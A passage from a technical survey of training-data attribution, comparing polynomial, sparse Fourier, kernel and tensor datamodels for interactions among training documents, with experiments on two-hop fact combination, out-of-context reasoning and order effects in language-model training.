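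Choosing a small training set was a better test of redundancy. With 500 CIFAR-10 images (1% of the training data), a network reached 35.3% accuracy with images selected by information gain and 30.8% with random images. Accuracy was 23.2% with images ranked by an influence function and 15.7% with TRAK. Much of the difference came from additive methods selecting too many images from some classes. Requiring equal numbers from every class improved their results substantially, but information gain still did better.

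## Fitting interaction models to many retraining runs

Estimates from a single trained model describe small changes to its training set. An analyst who can train the model hundreds or thousands of times can instead learn the subset function v(S) directly. The procedure is the same as for a linear datamodel, except that the fitted model includes interactions.

Retraining runs alone can't determine an interaction model. Twenty-four units have 16.8 million subsets, and 1,000 runs cover about 0.006% of them. Every method therefore has to assume that v(S) is simple in some way. It may assume that each term involves few units, that there are few terms, that similar subsets have similar values, or that v(S) can be written as a short sum of products. If the assumption is wrong, the method can predict worse than a plain sum of scores.

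### Few units in each term

A polynomial datamodel contains every product of up to k inclusion variables. With zᵢ equal to 1 if unit i is present and 0 if it isn't, the pairwise version is

v(S) ≈ a₀ + Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ,

where the last sum runs over all pairs. This is an ordinary linear regression with extra columns, so it is easy to fit. For 24 units it has 301 coefficients, or 2,325 if it also includes triples. For 1,000 units the pairwise version already has 500,501. Analysts usually add a penalty that shrinks the coefficients or sets most of them to zero.

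Geneticists fit the same model to DNA. *Genotype to Phenotype Mapping and the Fitness Landscape* used it for the lac promoter, a stretch of bacterial DNA that controls the genes for digesting lactose. The model had 25,201 coefficients and was fit to 129,000 observations, about five per coefficient, but it still needed a penalty because overfitting was a concern. A study of training data with as many observations would take 129,000 training runs.

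Limiting the degree of interactions also rules out some plausible effects. A pairwise model cannot represent the effect of three documents that matter only when all three are present, or the redundancy among three copies of one document.

### Few terms of any size

Another approach allows interactions among any number of units but assumes that most interactions are zero. The best evidence for this assumption comes from genetics. If a laboratory has measured all 2ⁿ combinations of n mutations, the Walsh–Hadamard transform converts the measurements into the 2ⁿ Fourier coefficients exactly, without fitting. Aghazadeh, Nisonoff and colleagues (2021), in *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks*, did this for four sets of bacterial measurements. In each, the five largest coefficients explained more than 80% of the variance.

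Some of these datasets have as few as 32 combinations, but larger ones show the same pattern. Park, Metzger and Thornton found that explaining 90% of the variation in protein function took between 6 and 44 terms, out of up to 160,000 possible terms, in every dataset except one whose experimenters had deliberately chosen sites that interact. Brookes, Aghazadeh and Listgarten (2022), in *On the sparsity of fitness functions and implications for learning*, also describe growing evidence that fitness functions are sparse, and ask how many measurements it takes to learn one.

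According to compressed sensing theory, the number of runs needed grows roughly with the number of non-zero terms times the logarithm of the number of possible terms. For 100 non-zero terms among the singles and pairs of 1,000 units, that product is about 1,300. The number actually needed is a multiple of this that depends on the noise, but it may still be far below the 500,501 runs that an unpenalised regression would need.

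Epistatic Net, the method of Aghazadeh and colleagues, builds the assumption that few interactions matter into a neural network that predicts fitness from a list of mutations. During training, the program computes the network's predictions for every possible combination of mutations, transforms them into Fourier coefficients, and adds the sum of the coefficients' absolute values to the loss. This penalty favours networks whose predictions involve few interactions, however many mutations each interaction includes. On a fluorescent protein with 13 variable sites, an ordinary network needed up to three times as many measurements to reach the same accuracy. The penalty would work equally well for a network that predicts retraining outcomes, because the extra predictions require no extra training runs.

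Listing every combination becomes impractical beyond about 25 sites. A larger-scale version of Epistatic Net therefore queries the network only on combinations chosen to group the unknown coefficients into sums. If a sum contains only one non-zero coefficient, the algorithm can identify that coefficient and subtract it from the other sums. This leaves more sums with only one, and the algorithm repeats the process, which is called peeling.

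### ProxySPEX

SPEX uses similar ideas from coding theory to find interactions in machine learning models. It removes carefully chosen combinations of parts, such as words in a prompt, and decodes the changes in output (Butler, Kang and colleagues, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, 2026). *ProxySPEX*, a later method from the same group, needs about a tenth as many observations and works with ordinary random subsets.

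These methods are related to Epistatic Net but don't appear to derive from it. Kannan Ramchandran cowrote Epistatic Net, *ProxySPEX* and SPRIGHT, a 2014 algorithm for sparse Walsh–Hadamard transforms. *ProxySPEX* cites SPRIGHT and a 2023 paper on sparse Fourier transforms that Ramchandran and Aghazadeh wrote with two of his *ProxySPEX* coauthors, but it doesn't cite Epistatic Net. Both lines of work seem to come from signal processing, with some of the same people applying it to proteins and to language models.

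ProxySPEX first fits gradient-boosted trees to the observed subsets and outcomes. These are small decision trees fitted one after another, each to the errors left by the previous trees. The method then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, keeps the largest, and re-estimates them by regression if that improves accuracy.

The conversion is exact. Take a tree for the redundant pair that first asks whether unit 1 is present. If so, it predicts 1. If not, it asks whether unit 2 is present, and predicts 1 or 0. With xᵢ = +1 for present and −1 for absent, the second question gives the function 1/2 + x₂/2. At the first question, the average of the two branches supplies the terms without x₁, and half their difference supplies the terms with x₁:

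- average of 1 and (1/2 + x₂/2): 3/4 + x₂/4
- half the difference, times x₁: x₁/4 − x₁x₂/4.

The total is 3/4 + x₁/4 + x₂/4 − x₁x₂/4, the same expansion as before.

Boosted trees work best if interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a group of units interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups also have strong effects. *ProxySPEX* tested this for words and image patches given to two trained models. For the largest interactions, more than 80% of the sets formed by leaving out one member were also among the largest. If a pair interacts but neither unit has any effect alone, a tree's first split gains nothing from using either unit, so the trees will probably miss the pair. In simulations, boosted trees did poorly on interactions without a hierarchy. They can also produce spurious interactions. When Aghazadeh and colleagues trained several models on about ten of 32 bacterial genotypes,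 boosted trees produced several false high-order terms. The trees' coefficients had an R² of 0.51 with the true ones, compared with 0.67 for Epistatic Net.

To test the method on training data, Butler and colleagues reused the 300,000 CIFAR-10 runs of Ilyas and colleagues, with the margin on each of 60 test images as the outcome. For one automobile, the strongest complementary group was a sports car with a similar low chassis, a boxy yellow truck, and a red delivery vehicle with a horizontal stripe. For a horse, the redundant group was a cluster of dogs with similar silhouettes. Butler and colleagues explain complementary groups in terms of decision boundaries and redundant groups in terms of repeated evidence, much as Heo and colleagues do.

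Training images from the wrong class usually lower the margin, so *ProxySPEX* reverses the sign when it labels groups that contain one. Two dog images that mislead the model about a horse are therefore labeled redundant if together they do less harm than the sum of their separate harms. The method also converts its coefficients to effects measured from the empty set, although every run used half the data. In one case, this conversion made a group of redundant bird images look complementary, because larger interactions among the birds had changed the sign.

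The examples are plausible, but there is little evidence for them. *ProxySPEX* reports no held-out accuracy for CIFAR-10 and no retraining to confirm the groups. Its other experiments used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n observations for n units, but the CIFAR-10 experiment used only 0.38 times n log₂ n. An analyst could set aside some of the runs and use them to test a suspected pair without any new training. Even 30,000 runs would include about 7,500 with both images, 7,500 with neither, and 7,500 with each one alone.

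### Similar outcomes on similar subsets

A kernel surrogate predicts the outcome for a subset from the outcomes on similar subsets. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, measure similarity with

k(S, S′) = exp(−γ × number of units that are in only one of S and S′).

The prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities between the new subset and every subset in the sample. There is one weight per run, so adding units doesn't add parameters.

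The Fourier expansion shows what this assumes about interactions. For a single unit, the kernel is 1 if the two subsets agree and e^(−γ) if they differ. Multiplying over all units gives every possible Fourier term some weight, but the weight falls by a factor of

ρ = (1 − e^(−γ))/(1 + e^(−γ))

for each unit in the term. The fitting procedure penalises the square of each coefficient in inverse proportion to its weight. With γ = 0.2, ρ is about 0.1, so a pair coefficient incurs ten times the penalty of an equally large single-unit coefficient, and a three-way coefficient a hundred times. A kernel surrogate can therefore represent interactions of any degree but demands more evidence for larger ones. It should suit a function with many modest pair interactions better than one with a strong interaction among ten documents.

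Zhang and colleagues compared it with a linear surrogate on five problems. In two, a small transformer learned arithmetic modulo 97. In two more, the units were examples in a language model's prompt, so these involved no training. In the last, the units were robot-control tasks on which a reinforcement-learning agent trained. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes.

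| Problem | Linear | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Modular quadratic | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment (prompt examples) | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Coin flips (prompt examples) | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Robot control | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The kernel did better on all five, with an average relative gain of about 25%. These correlations are over random subsets, so they don't show that the kernel better predicts the effect of deleting a single unit, although Zhang and colleagues describe the gain as a 25% higher correlation with leave-one-out effects. The largest gain, on modular addition, is also the least certain, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across five runs.

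Zhang and colleagues avoid thousands of training runs by estimating the outcomes used for fitting. They compute the model's gradients once, at its initial parameters, and treat training on each subset as a logistic regression with those gradients as features. The approximation changed the model's outputs by 0.4% to 2.4% on average. However, because the gradients stay the same for every subset, the method probably can't detect an interaction in which one document changes which features a network learns from another. An analyst would need real training runs to detect it.

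### Degree and rank

Interaction degree is one measure of how complicated a subset function is, and rank is another. Heidari and colleagues base their tensor network datamodels on rank. A tensor is a table with any number of dimensions. The outcomes for n units fill a tensor with n dimensions, each of size two (unit present or absent). Each training run reveals one entry, and the task is to fill in the rest.

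The CP rank of v is the smallest number R for which v can be written as a sum of R products, each with one factor per unit:

v(S) = Σ (αᵣ₁ + βᵣ₁z₁)(αᵣ₂ + βᵣ₂z₂) … (αᵣₙ + βᵣₙzₙ),

where the sum runs over r from 1 to R. Each factor has two parameters, so the model has 2nR in all, or 192 for 24 units at rank four.

Suppose ten documents have an effect only when all ten are present, so that v = z₁z₂…z₁₀. This function has degree ten but rank one, because it is a single product. If the ten documents are instead interchangeable copies, v = 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)…(1 − z₁₀), which also has degree ten but rank two.

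| Ten documents | Degree | Terms, counting additions | Fourier terms | CP rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work only together | 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 1 |
| Interchangeable copies | 10 | 1,023 | 1,024 | 2 |
| Purely additive, with equal effects | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

A pairwise model can't represent either of the first two functions. A search for a few large Fourier coefficients would also work poorly, because each function spreads its interactions over about a thousand coefficients of size 1/1,024. A low-rank model describes both easily. Switching between counting additions and counting removals only rewrites each of its factors, so its rank stays the same, whereas a sparse model may not stay sparse.

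The last row shows that a low-degree function can have high rank. A sum of ten separate effects has degree one but CP rank ten. Two products can approximate it as closely as desired, since ((1 + εz₁)…(1 + εz₁₀) − 1)/ε approaches z₁ + … + z₁₀ as ε shrinks, but this requires subtracting two very large numbers. Fitting a linear model first and then fitting the tensor to the residual avoids this problem, and Heidari and colleagues also test such a hybrid.

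Redundancy and complementarity often occur together. A question may require two facts, each of which appears in three documents. The model then answers correctly if

v = [1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)] × [1 − (1 − z₄)(1 − z₅)(1 − z₆)]

equals 1. Multiplied out, this has 49 terms and degree six, but its CP rank is four.

A second kind of model, the tensor train, can be more compact. It goes through the units in a fixed order and carries a short list of numbers from each unit to the next. At each unit it multiplies the list by one of two matrices, depending on whether the unit is present. The length of the list is the rank. For the function above, two numbers are enough if the three sources of each fact are next to each other. One records whether the earlier facts are covered, and the other whether they are covered while the current fact still lacks a source. If the sources of the two facts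 alternate, the list needs four numbers to track both facts at once. With k interleaved facts it can need 2ᵏ. The rank a tensor train needs therefore depends on the order of the units, unlike the rank of a CP model.

### The 24-group reasoning task

Heidari and colleagues built a task with this structure. Each query gives a starting number and three relations, each of which adds a fixed amount modulo 31. For example, starting from 2 and adding 4, 7 and 3 in turn gives 6, 13 and then 16. The model has to work out each step. The task has ten sequences of relations. In each sequence, examples of two relations come from optional groups of training data, and examples of the third come from background data that every model sees. There are 24 optional groups, and three of them contain identical examples of each optional relation.

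They trained a small transformer from scratch on each random subset of the groups and measured the log probability of the correct final answer. They then compared datamodels on 256 new subsets. The table gives the normalised error, the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcomes, so always predicting the average would score 1. The last column gives the typical error in the predicted change in log probability from removing all three groups that teach one relation.

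| Datamodel | 256 runs | 512 runs | 1,024 runs | Error for joint removal, 1,024 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.749 | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Pairwise | 0.626 | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Three-way | 0.669 | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Sparse three-way | 0.859 | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Kernel | 0.562 | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| CP | 0.490 | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.472 | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

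With 1,024 runs, the linear model had an error of 0.669 and the tensor train had an error of 0.071. Both tensor models did better with 512 runs than every other model in the table did with 1,024. This is strong evidence that the right assumption about structure can replace many training runs.

The task suits these models unusually well, however, because its designers knew that its ideal subset function had low rank. The tensor train also had help with the order of the units, since one of the two orders available to it came from the known list of which groups teach which relation. An analyst of an ordinary corpus may not have that information. The CP model doesn't depend on order and did nearly as well, so the ordering can't explain most of the gain. But low rank alone doesn't guarantee success. A third tensor model, which arranges the units in a tree, had an error of 0.766 with 1,024 runs,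 which was worse than the linear model's.

Errors on random subsets did not predict errors for joint removal. The sparse three-way model was clearly better than the pairwise model on random subsets, but its error for joint removal was three times as large. Random subsets contain about 12 groups, whereas joint removal leaves 21. Only about one random subset in 8,000 has exactly 21 groups, so every model has to extrapolate, and a model that fits well near 12 groups may extrapolate badly.

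### Results on fine-tuned models

The advantage was smaller on less artificial tasks. In the Sport–Music task, which teaches a language model associations between sports and music, Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on 88 different combinations of ten groups of documents. The linear model had an average R² of 0.579 on held-out combinations and the pairwise model 0.565, so adding pair terms didn't help. A single CP model reached 0.668, and averaging several CP models raised this to 0.734.

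These figures are averages over 15 ways of dividing the same runs, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.11. The fit also depended on its random starting point. Picking the best of eight fits gave an average R² of 0.616, lower than that of the single fit, whereas averaging all eight gave 0.719. Averaging several fits is therefore a sensible default, and it takes almost no compute compared with fine-tuning.

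Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, RoBERTa, on all 256 combinations of eight groups from AG News, a news-classification dataset. This gave them the exact Shapley values, which they compared with estimates from 128 of the combinations. The typical relative error was 0.356 for the linear model, 0.337 for the kernel and 0.329 for the tensor train. KernelSHAP, a method designed to estimate Shapley values, had an error of 0.123. When they combined the results over all run budgets, kernel and low-degree models did better than the tensor models.

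Tensor models did much better with a simpler classifier on the same dataset. The classifier was naive Bayes, which counts how often words occur in each class. With 128 observations, the normalised error was 0.522 for the linear model, 0.131 for the kernel and 0.041 for the tensor train. The choice of groups probably explains this. The ten groups split each of the four news classes into two or three parts, so a subset could lack every example of a class. Parts of the same class were then substitutes for one another, much like the sources of a relation in the reasoning task.

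Kernels were more accurate in another test, which trained a logistic regression on ten groups of text representations, three of which had wrong labels. The kernel's estimates of pair interactions had a typical error of 0.019, compared with 0.062 for the tensor train and 0.230 for the linear model.

### Attention models of yeast crosses

Polynomial, kernel and tensor models fix the form of the interactions in advance. An attention model, the kind of network used in language models, has more freedom to learn which units affect one another. *Inferring genotype-phenotype maps using attention models* applied one to data from an earlier experiment, which had measured the growth of about 100,000 offspring of two yeast strains in 18 environments.

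The network represents each genetic variant by a learned list of 12 numbers. In each of three layers, it scores how relevant every variant is to every other and updates each list with a weighted average of information from the rest. A linear regression then converts the final lists into a growth rate. For 1,000 variants, the network has 25,297 parameters, about a twentieth as many as a pairwise model.

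In simulations with four-way interactions among 100 variants, the attention model predicted better than linear and pairwise regressions. With 300 interacting variants it was no better than regression, probably because 100,000 individuals were too few. On the real yeast data it beat the linear model but was no better than a pairwise model of the known causal variants. Its attention weights were also hard to interpret, so finding out whether two variants interact would require calculating the four-term interaction from the network's predictions.

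A single network trained on yeast growth at several temperatures learned to predict growth at a new temperature from as few as 100 measurements there. The same approach could be useful for datamodels, with test examples in place of temperatures. A network trained on many test examples might need far fewer training runs to make predictions for a new one. But the original network learned from about 70,000 yeast genotypes, and that many training runs is realistic only for small models.

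### Several scores from one fit

A fitted datamodel can estimate a unit's effect relative to more than one reference dataset. Let gᵢ(t) be the average effect of adding unit i when each of the others is present with probability t. Heidari and colleagues show that the leave-one-out effect is gᵢ(1), the average effect over random halves is gᵢ(½), and the Shapley value is the average of gᵢ(t) over all t from 0 to 1.

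The curve is g(t) = 1 − t for each copy in the redundant pair and g(t) = t for each complementary document. Both average ½, the Shapley value that the two pairs share, but the first falls and the second rises, so plotting the curve lets an analyst tell the pairs apart. An additive unit has a flat curve, but a flat curve doesn't prove additivity, since interactions with different partners can cancel. The ends of the curve are less reliable if all the training runs used random halves of the data.

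### Choosing a model

The safest way to choose a model is to fit several kinds, always including a linear one, to the same runs and compare them on subsets not used for fitting or tuning. If the decision concerns a particular kind of subset, such as the full corpus without one publisher's archive, some of the held-out runs should be of that kind. In the 24-group task, random subsets alone would have favoured the sparse three-way model over the pairwise one, even though the three-way model was a bad choice for predicting joint removals. Repeating a few held-out runs with different seeds shows how much of the remaining error is noise that no datamodel could predict.

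The number of units limits which models are practical. With eight units, it may be possible to train on all 256 subsets, which makes fitting a model unnecessary. With a few dozen, every model described here is practical. A full pairwise regression becomes unwieldy at around a thousand units. Kernel and tensor models can handle hundreds, but the choice between them may matter less. Heidari and colleagues tested both on 500 candidate examples for a language model's prompt, using 1,000 observations. The two models had almost identical errors on one task, and the kernel model's error was about 4% lower on the other. With tens of thousands of units, a sparse method such as ProxySPEX is one of the few options, unless the analyst merges units or first screens for suspects.

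The number of runs matters as much as the number of units. On a task that recognises physical activities from sensor data, with ten groups, a polynomial had the lowest error with 128 observations (0.671), but with 512, a tensor train did far better (0.151, compared with 0.405 for the linear model). Flexible models need enough runs to outperform simpler ones. If a neural network needs runs equal to 20% of the possible pairs, as Arcadia Science's figure suggests, it would need about 55 runs for 24 units but about 100,000 for 1,000.

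The model that finds interactions best may not select the best training data, so anyone who wants to choose data should test selection directly. In a 12-group version of the reasoning task, three relations were optional and each had two sources. Heidari and colleagues used each datamodel to rank all 220 triples of groups by their predicted three-way interaction. Eight of the triples cover all three relations, and a ranking that put those eight first would have an average precision of 1. With 160 new runs, the tensor train scored 0.762, the three-way polynomial 0.318 and the kernel 0.089. They then used each model to pick the best set of four groups. With all three models, the sets picked covered every relation for all ten sequences of relations.

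In the 24-group task, the tensor train became worse at selection as its predictions improved. With 512 runs, its top choice of three groups covered both optional relations for all ten sequences. With 1,024 runs, it did so for only eight, the same as the linear model. The three-way polynomial, the kernel and the CP model were right for all ten. Selection depends on predictions for a few small, unusual subsets, and random halves of 24 groups almost never contain only three. Selection also requires only that the best set rank first, so a model can get most interactions wrong and still choose well. A few extra training runs on the top candidates from several models would show which set to use.

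## Testing combinations and order of documents in language models

Researchers can directly test whether a language model's behaviour depends on two documents jointly by training versions of it with neither document, with each one alone, and with both. The best-known experiments on how models combine facts mainly ran the condition with both, so they often suggest an interaction without testing for it. Order needs a separate test because the subset function averages over it.

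### The four-condition design

Suppose document A says that Russ is married to Hay, and document B says that Hay was born in a town called Showing. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on made-up facts like these and asked where Russ's spouse was born. Because the people are fictional, the model can't have learned the answer before this training. The table shows a full test, with hypothetical log-odds that the model answers "Showing".

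| Condition | First slot | Second slot | Log-odds of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | filler | filler | −8 |
| A only | A | filler | −7 |
| B only | filler | B | −5 |
| Both | A | B | 2 |

Document A alone raises the log-odds by 1, from −8 to −7. Document B alone raises them by 3, to −5, perhaps because it makes Showing familiar as a birthplace. If the effects were additive, the model with both documents would have log-odds of −4. The actual value is 2, so the interaction is 6.

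The filler keeps the amount of data and the number of training steps the same in all four conditions. Without it, the model with both documents would train for longer than the others. The filler should match the missing document in length and format, for example by giving another fictional person's birthplace. It must not mention Russ, Hay or Showing. Repeating the remaining document would be a poor substitute for filler, because the A-only model would then train on A twice as often as the model with both. All other documents should stay in the same positions in every run.

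The experimenter should also test each model on whom Russ married and where Hay was born. If the model trained on both documents can't answer these questions, its failure on the combined question shows only that it didn't learn the facts.

Training a separate model for each condition may take many repetitions to overcome seed noise. Made-up facts allow a design that needs fewer runs. The experimenter invents 400 such pairs of facts, assigns 100 at random to each condition, and trains one model on the whole collection, so every condition has the same training steps and total data. If the model answers 20% of the combined questions in the "both" group and none in the others, the interaction is 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.04. The design assumes that the pairs don't affect one another, and a few more seeds are still needed to show that the result holds across runs.

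### Inferring what no document states

Out-of-context reasoning is a model's ability to draw conclusions from training documents that are not in its prompt. In an early demonstration, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and five hidden ones, labeled with names such as "City 50337". Each hidden city had about 5,000 training examples, none of which identified it. When asked which city a name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average.

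Combining evidence in this way doesn't require an interaction, as another of their tasks shows. Models trained on individual coin flips had to distinguish a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that lands heads 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each head adds log(0.8/0.7) = 0.13 to the log-odds in favour of the 80% coin, whatever the other flips were. An ideal learner is therefore additive in log-odds, even though it needs at least 122 flips to be 90% confident.

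In a different task, with hidden values of zero or one, the training data stated only whether sums of several values were odd or even. If one document covers X₁ + X₂ + X₃ and another covers X₂ + X₃, neither alone gives a learner with no prior preference any information about X₁, but together they determine it. The two documents are therefore complementary on any outcome scale. The fine-tuned models gave the correct values an average probability of 80%.

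Treutlein and colleagues compared these results with answers to the same questions about other variables, to rule out a general preference for certain answers. Their main experiments had no condition with only part of the evidence, so the experiments suggest an interaction in the odd-or-even task but do not test for one.

The mechanism behind out-of-context reasoning may also be simpler than the conclusions the model reaches. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. They found that in many published examples of out-of-context reasoning, the fine-tuning essentially added one constant vector to the model's internal activations, which steered it towards a general concept. If many documents each push the model slightly in the same direction, their effects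 could be close to additive.

### The Sport–Music task

The Sport–Music task comes closer to requiring a combination of documents. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) divided fictional people into five groups and gave each group its own sport and its own answer about music. The training data included every person's sport but the music answer for only 20% of them. They then tested models on the music answers for the rest.

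Suppose Raul and Ann belong to a group that plays tennis and likes jazz. The training data include statements that Raul plays tennis, that Ann plays tennis and that Ann likes jazz. The model has to infer that Raul likes jazz too. The pairing of tennis and jazz is arbitrary, so this is a false generalisation, which Huang and colleagues call hallucination. A comparison task used the cities where people live and the languages they speak, so the inference was sensible. The researchers also ran that task with the languages reassigned to the wrong cities.

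The table shows the average rank each model gave the expected answer among the ten possible answers, where 0 is best. A model that ranked the five music answers above the rest, but in random order, would average 2.

| Model | City–Language | City–Language, reassigned | Sport–Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 0.40 |
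| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.63 |

All five models did better than 2 on Sport–Music, so they had learned something about which sport goes with which music. As few as four people per group with both facts could be enough for a model to learn this.

In the four-condition design, Raul's sport would be A, and the documents that link tennis to jazz would be B. Neither should be enough alone, because the model needs the link to infer Raul's music from his sport, and can only guess among the five groups if it doesn't know his sport. B is itself a combination, because Ann's sport and her music are both needed to establish the link, although another person's two facts could replace hers. The outcome therefore depends on a mixture of complementary and redundant units, which an additive score cannot represent.

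Huang and colleagues report only the condition with both A and B, so this argument is inferred from how the task works. Heidari and colleagues provide further indirect evidence, since their low-rank datamodels predicted outcomes on a version of the task better than a linear one did. In City–Language, by contrast, the model has already learned from pretraining that people in Paris speak French, so a single fine-tuning document stating where someone lives may be enough for it to infer their language.

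Whether the documents interact also depends on how the model learns. Huang and colleagues trained two very small transformers on a symbolic version of the task. One had two separate weight matrices where the other had a single matrix that did the same job. Only the one with separate matrices inferred the missing answers. Huang and colleagues prove that its training favours a combined matrix with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Roughly speaking, this favours a few shared patterns over separate entries for each person, so Raul's missing answer follows the pattern of his group. An interaction measured in one architecture may therefore be absent in another trained on the same documents.

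### Two-hop questions

The question about Russ's spouse is a two-hop question, because the model must first identify Hay and then recall where Hay was born. Balesni and colleagues created 693 such two-fact chains and phrased each question in 30 ways. For 450 of the chains, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the model to combine facts. For the other 243, they trained the model only on the two separate facts and then tested it on the two-hop questions.

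All four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) learned the separate facts well. When they could write out their reasoning, they answered most two-hop questions correctly, but when they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. For the two models whose losses Balesni and colleagues could measure, the loss on the correct answers was about the same as on randomly shuffled ones. An interaction too weak to change the answers would probably still have lowered the loss on the correct ones, so this result is better evidence against an interaction than accuracy alone.

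The same two documents can therefore be complementary or have no detectable joint effect, depending on whether the model is allowed to reason before it answers. An experimenter has to specify whether reasoning is allowed, along with the outcome scale.

Balesni and colleagues then put both facts about a chain in the same training document, and Llama now answered some two-hop questions immediately. They tentatively suggest that the model learns to associate Russ directly with Showing when the two names appear together. If so, splitting the document in two removes the effect. Anyone who treats whole documents as training units would credit this document with an effect that its two facts don't have separately.

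In another experiment, only one of the two facts was new. Llama learned, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name Scala's creator, which it might know from pretraining. It recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. If it had combined them whenever it knew both, its accuracy would have been about 64%, but without written reasoning it was roughly 20%, so recalling both facts was evidently not enough. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports a similar result for a related kind of inference. Models could recall some facts without generalising from them, and how linearly a model represented a relation before fine-tuning predicted generalisation better than recall did.

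None of these experiments included all four conditions. The chance-level result is still informative, because a model that can't answer with both facts is unlikely to answer with only one. The 20% result suggests an interaction between fine-tuning and pretraining data, but testing for this interaction would require a model whose pretraining lacked the older fact. The models also date from 2024, and Balesni and colleagues leave open how the ability changes with model size.

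### Testing the effect of order

A document near the end of training may affect the final model more simply because less training follows it. To separate this from a true order effect, an experimenter needs to test each document alone in both positions. Write v(AB) for the outcome when A comes before B, and use a dot for filler. The interaction when A comes first is

v(AB) − v(A·) − v(·B) + v(··),

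and the interaction when B comes first is

v(BA) − v(B·) − v(·A) + v(··).

If these differ, the order changes how the two documents work together. The test takes seven conditions instead of four.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested whether the order of groups of documents matters. They paired cities with random animals and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John Doe "dax" Tokyo, and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe "wug" the tiger. They trained OLMo-7B on the "dax" facts first, on the "wug" implications first, or on a mixture. They then taught each model "dax" facts about new people and tested whether it could infer the corresponding "wug" statements.

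All three models learned the original facts and implications, but the one trained on the implications first was significantly worse at inferring new ones. Feng and colleagues found the effect in three other models as well. They suggest that a model that has already learned a fact can learn an implication by retrieving the fact from its weights, and can later reuse this procedure for new facts. A model trained on the implication first has to memorise it. Memorisation can't fully explain the results, because even the implications-first model generalised a little.

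A second experiment gives stronger evidence for this explanation. Feng and colleagues trained a model on a different assignment of people to cities, then added to its weights the change that learning the implications had produced in another model. They measured the average rank of the new implications, where lower is better. The rank was 9.13 before the addition. It fell only to 8.38 when the other model had learned the implications without the facts, but to 1.13 when that model had learned the facts first. The other model therefore learned something reusable from the implications only if it already knew the facts.

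### Simulating a training run

Testing every order of even ten documents would take over three million runs. *Simfluence*, the method of Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, predicts the loss at each step of a run from the sequence of training examples. When the model trains on one example at a time, the rule is

new loss = α × old loss + β,

where α and β are two numbers for each training example. An example with α = 0.5 and β = 0 halves the loss on the test example, and one with α = 1 and β = −1 lowers it by 1. An ordinary additive method has only β.

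Suppose the loss starts at 4, example 1 halves it, and example 2 lowers it by 1.

| Order | Starting loss | After one example | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, then 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |

Alone, example 1 halves the loss from 4 to 2 and example 2 lowers it by 1, so an additive method predicts a final loss of 1 in either order. This is correct if example 1 comes first. If example 2 comes first, example 1 halves a loss of 3 instead of 4, so the final loss is 1.5 and the interaction is +0.5. For a loss, a positive interaction means redundancy, so these two examples are redundant only when example 2 comes first.

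In general, swapping two examples changes the final loss by β₂(1 − α₁) − β₁(1 − α₂). If both examples only multiply the loss, their order doesn't affect the final loss. Two examples that each halve a loss of 100 leave it at 25, although the first lowers it by 50 and the second by 25. Each example then changes the logarithm of the loss by a fixed amount, so a purely multiplicative simulator is an additive model of the log loss. The simulator needs both α and β to represent an effect of order on the final loss.

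To estimate α and β for a training example, an analyst records the test loss before and after each step that includes it and fits a straight line. This doesn't require gradients, but it takes several training runs and a separate simulator for each test example. Guu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with about three billion parameters 32 times for each combination of dataset, model and fine-tuning method. They used 22 runs to fit and tune the simulator and ten to test it. The table compares the simulator with two additive methods: TracIn, calculated from ten checkpoints, and a version of the simulator with only β. Each cell gives the mean squared error in the predicted loss, followed by the rank correlation between predicted and actual final losses.

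| Task | TracIn | Additive simulator | Full simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (choosing a plausible alternative) | 5.87 / 0.45 | 2.51 / 0.79 | 1.50 / 0.89 |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 3.32 / 0.04 | 3.10 / 0.54 | 0.82 / 0.89 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | not tested | 7.06 / 0.26 | 0.91 / 0.38 |

The first two rows are for fine-tuning only a small number of parameters, and the last is for fine-tuning the whole model. The full simulator had a lower error than the additive one in every setting, but it didn't always rank losses best. When Guu and colleagues fine-tuned all of a T5 model on COPA, a version with only α had a correlation of 0.67, and the full simulator had 0.57.

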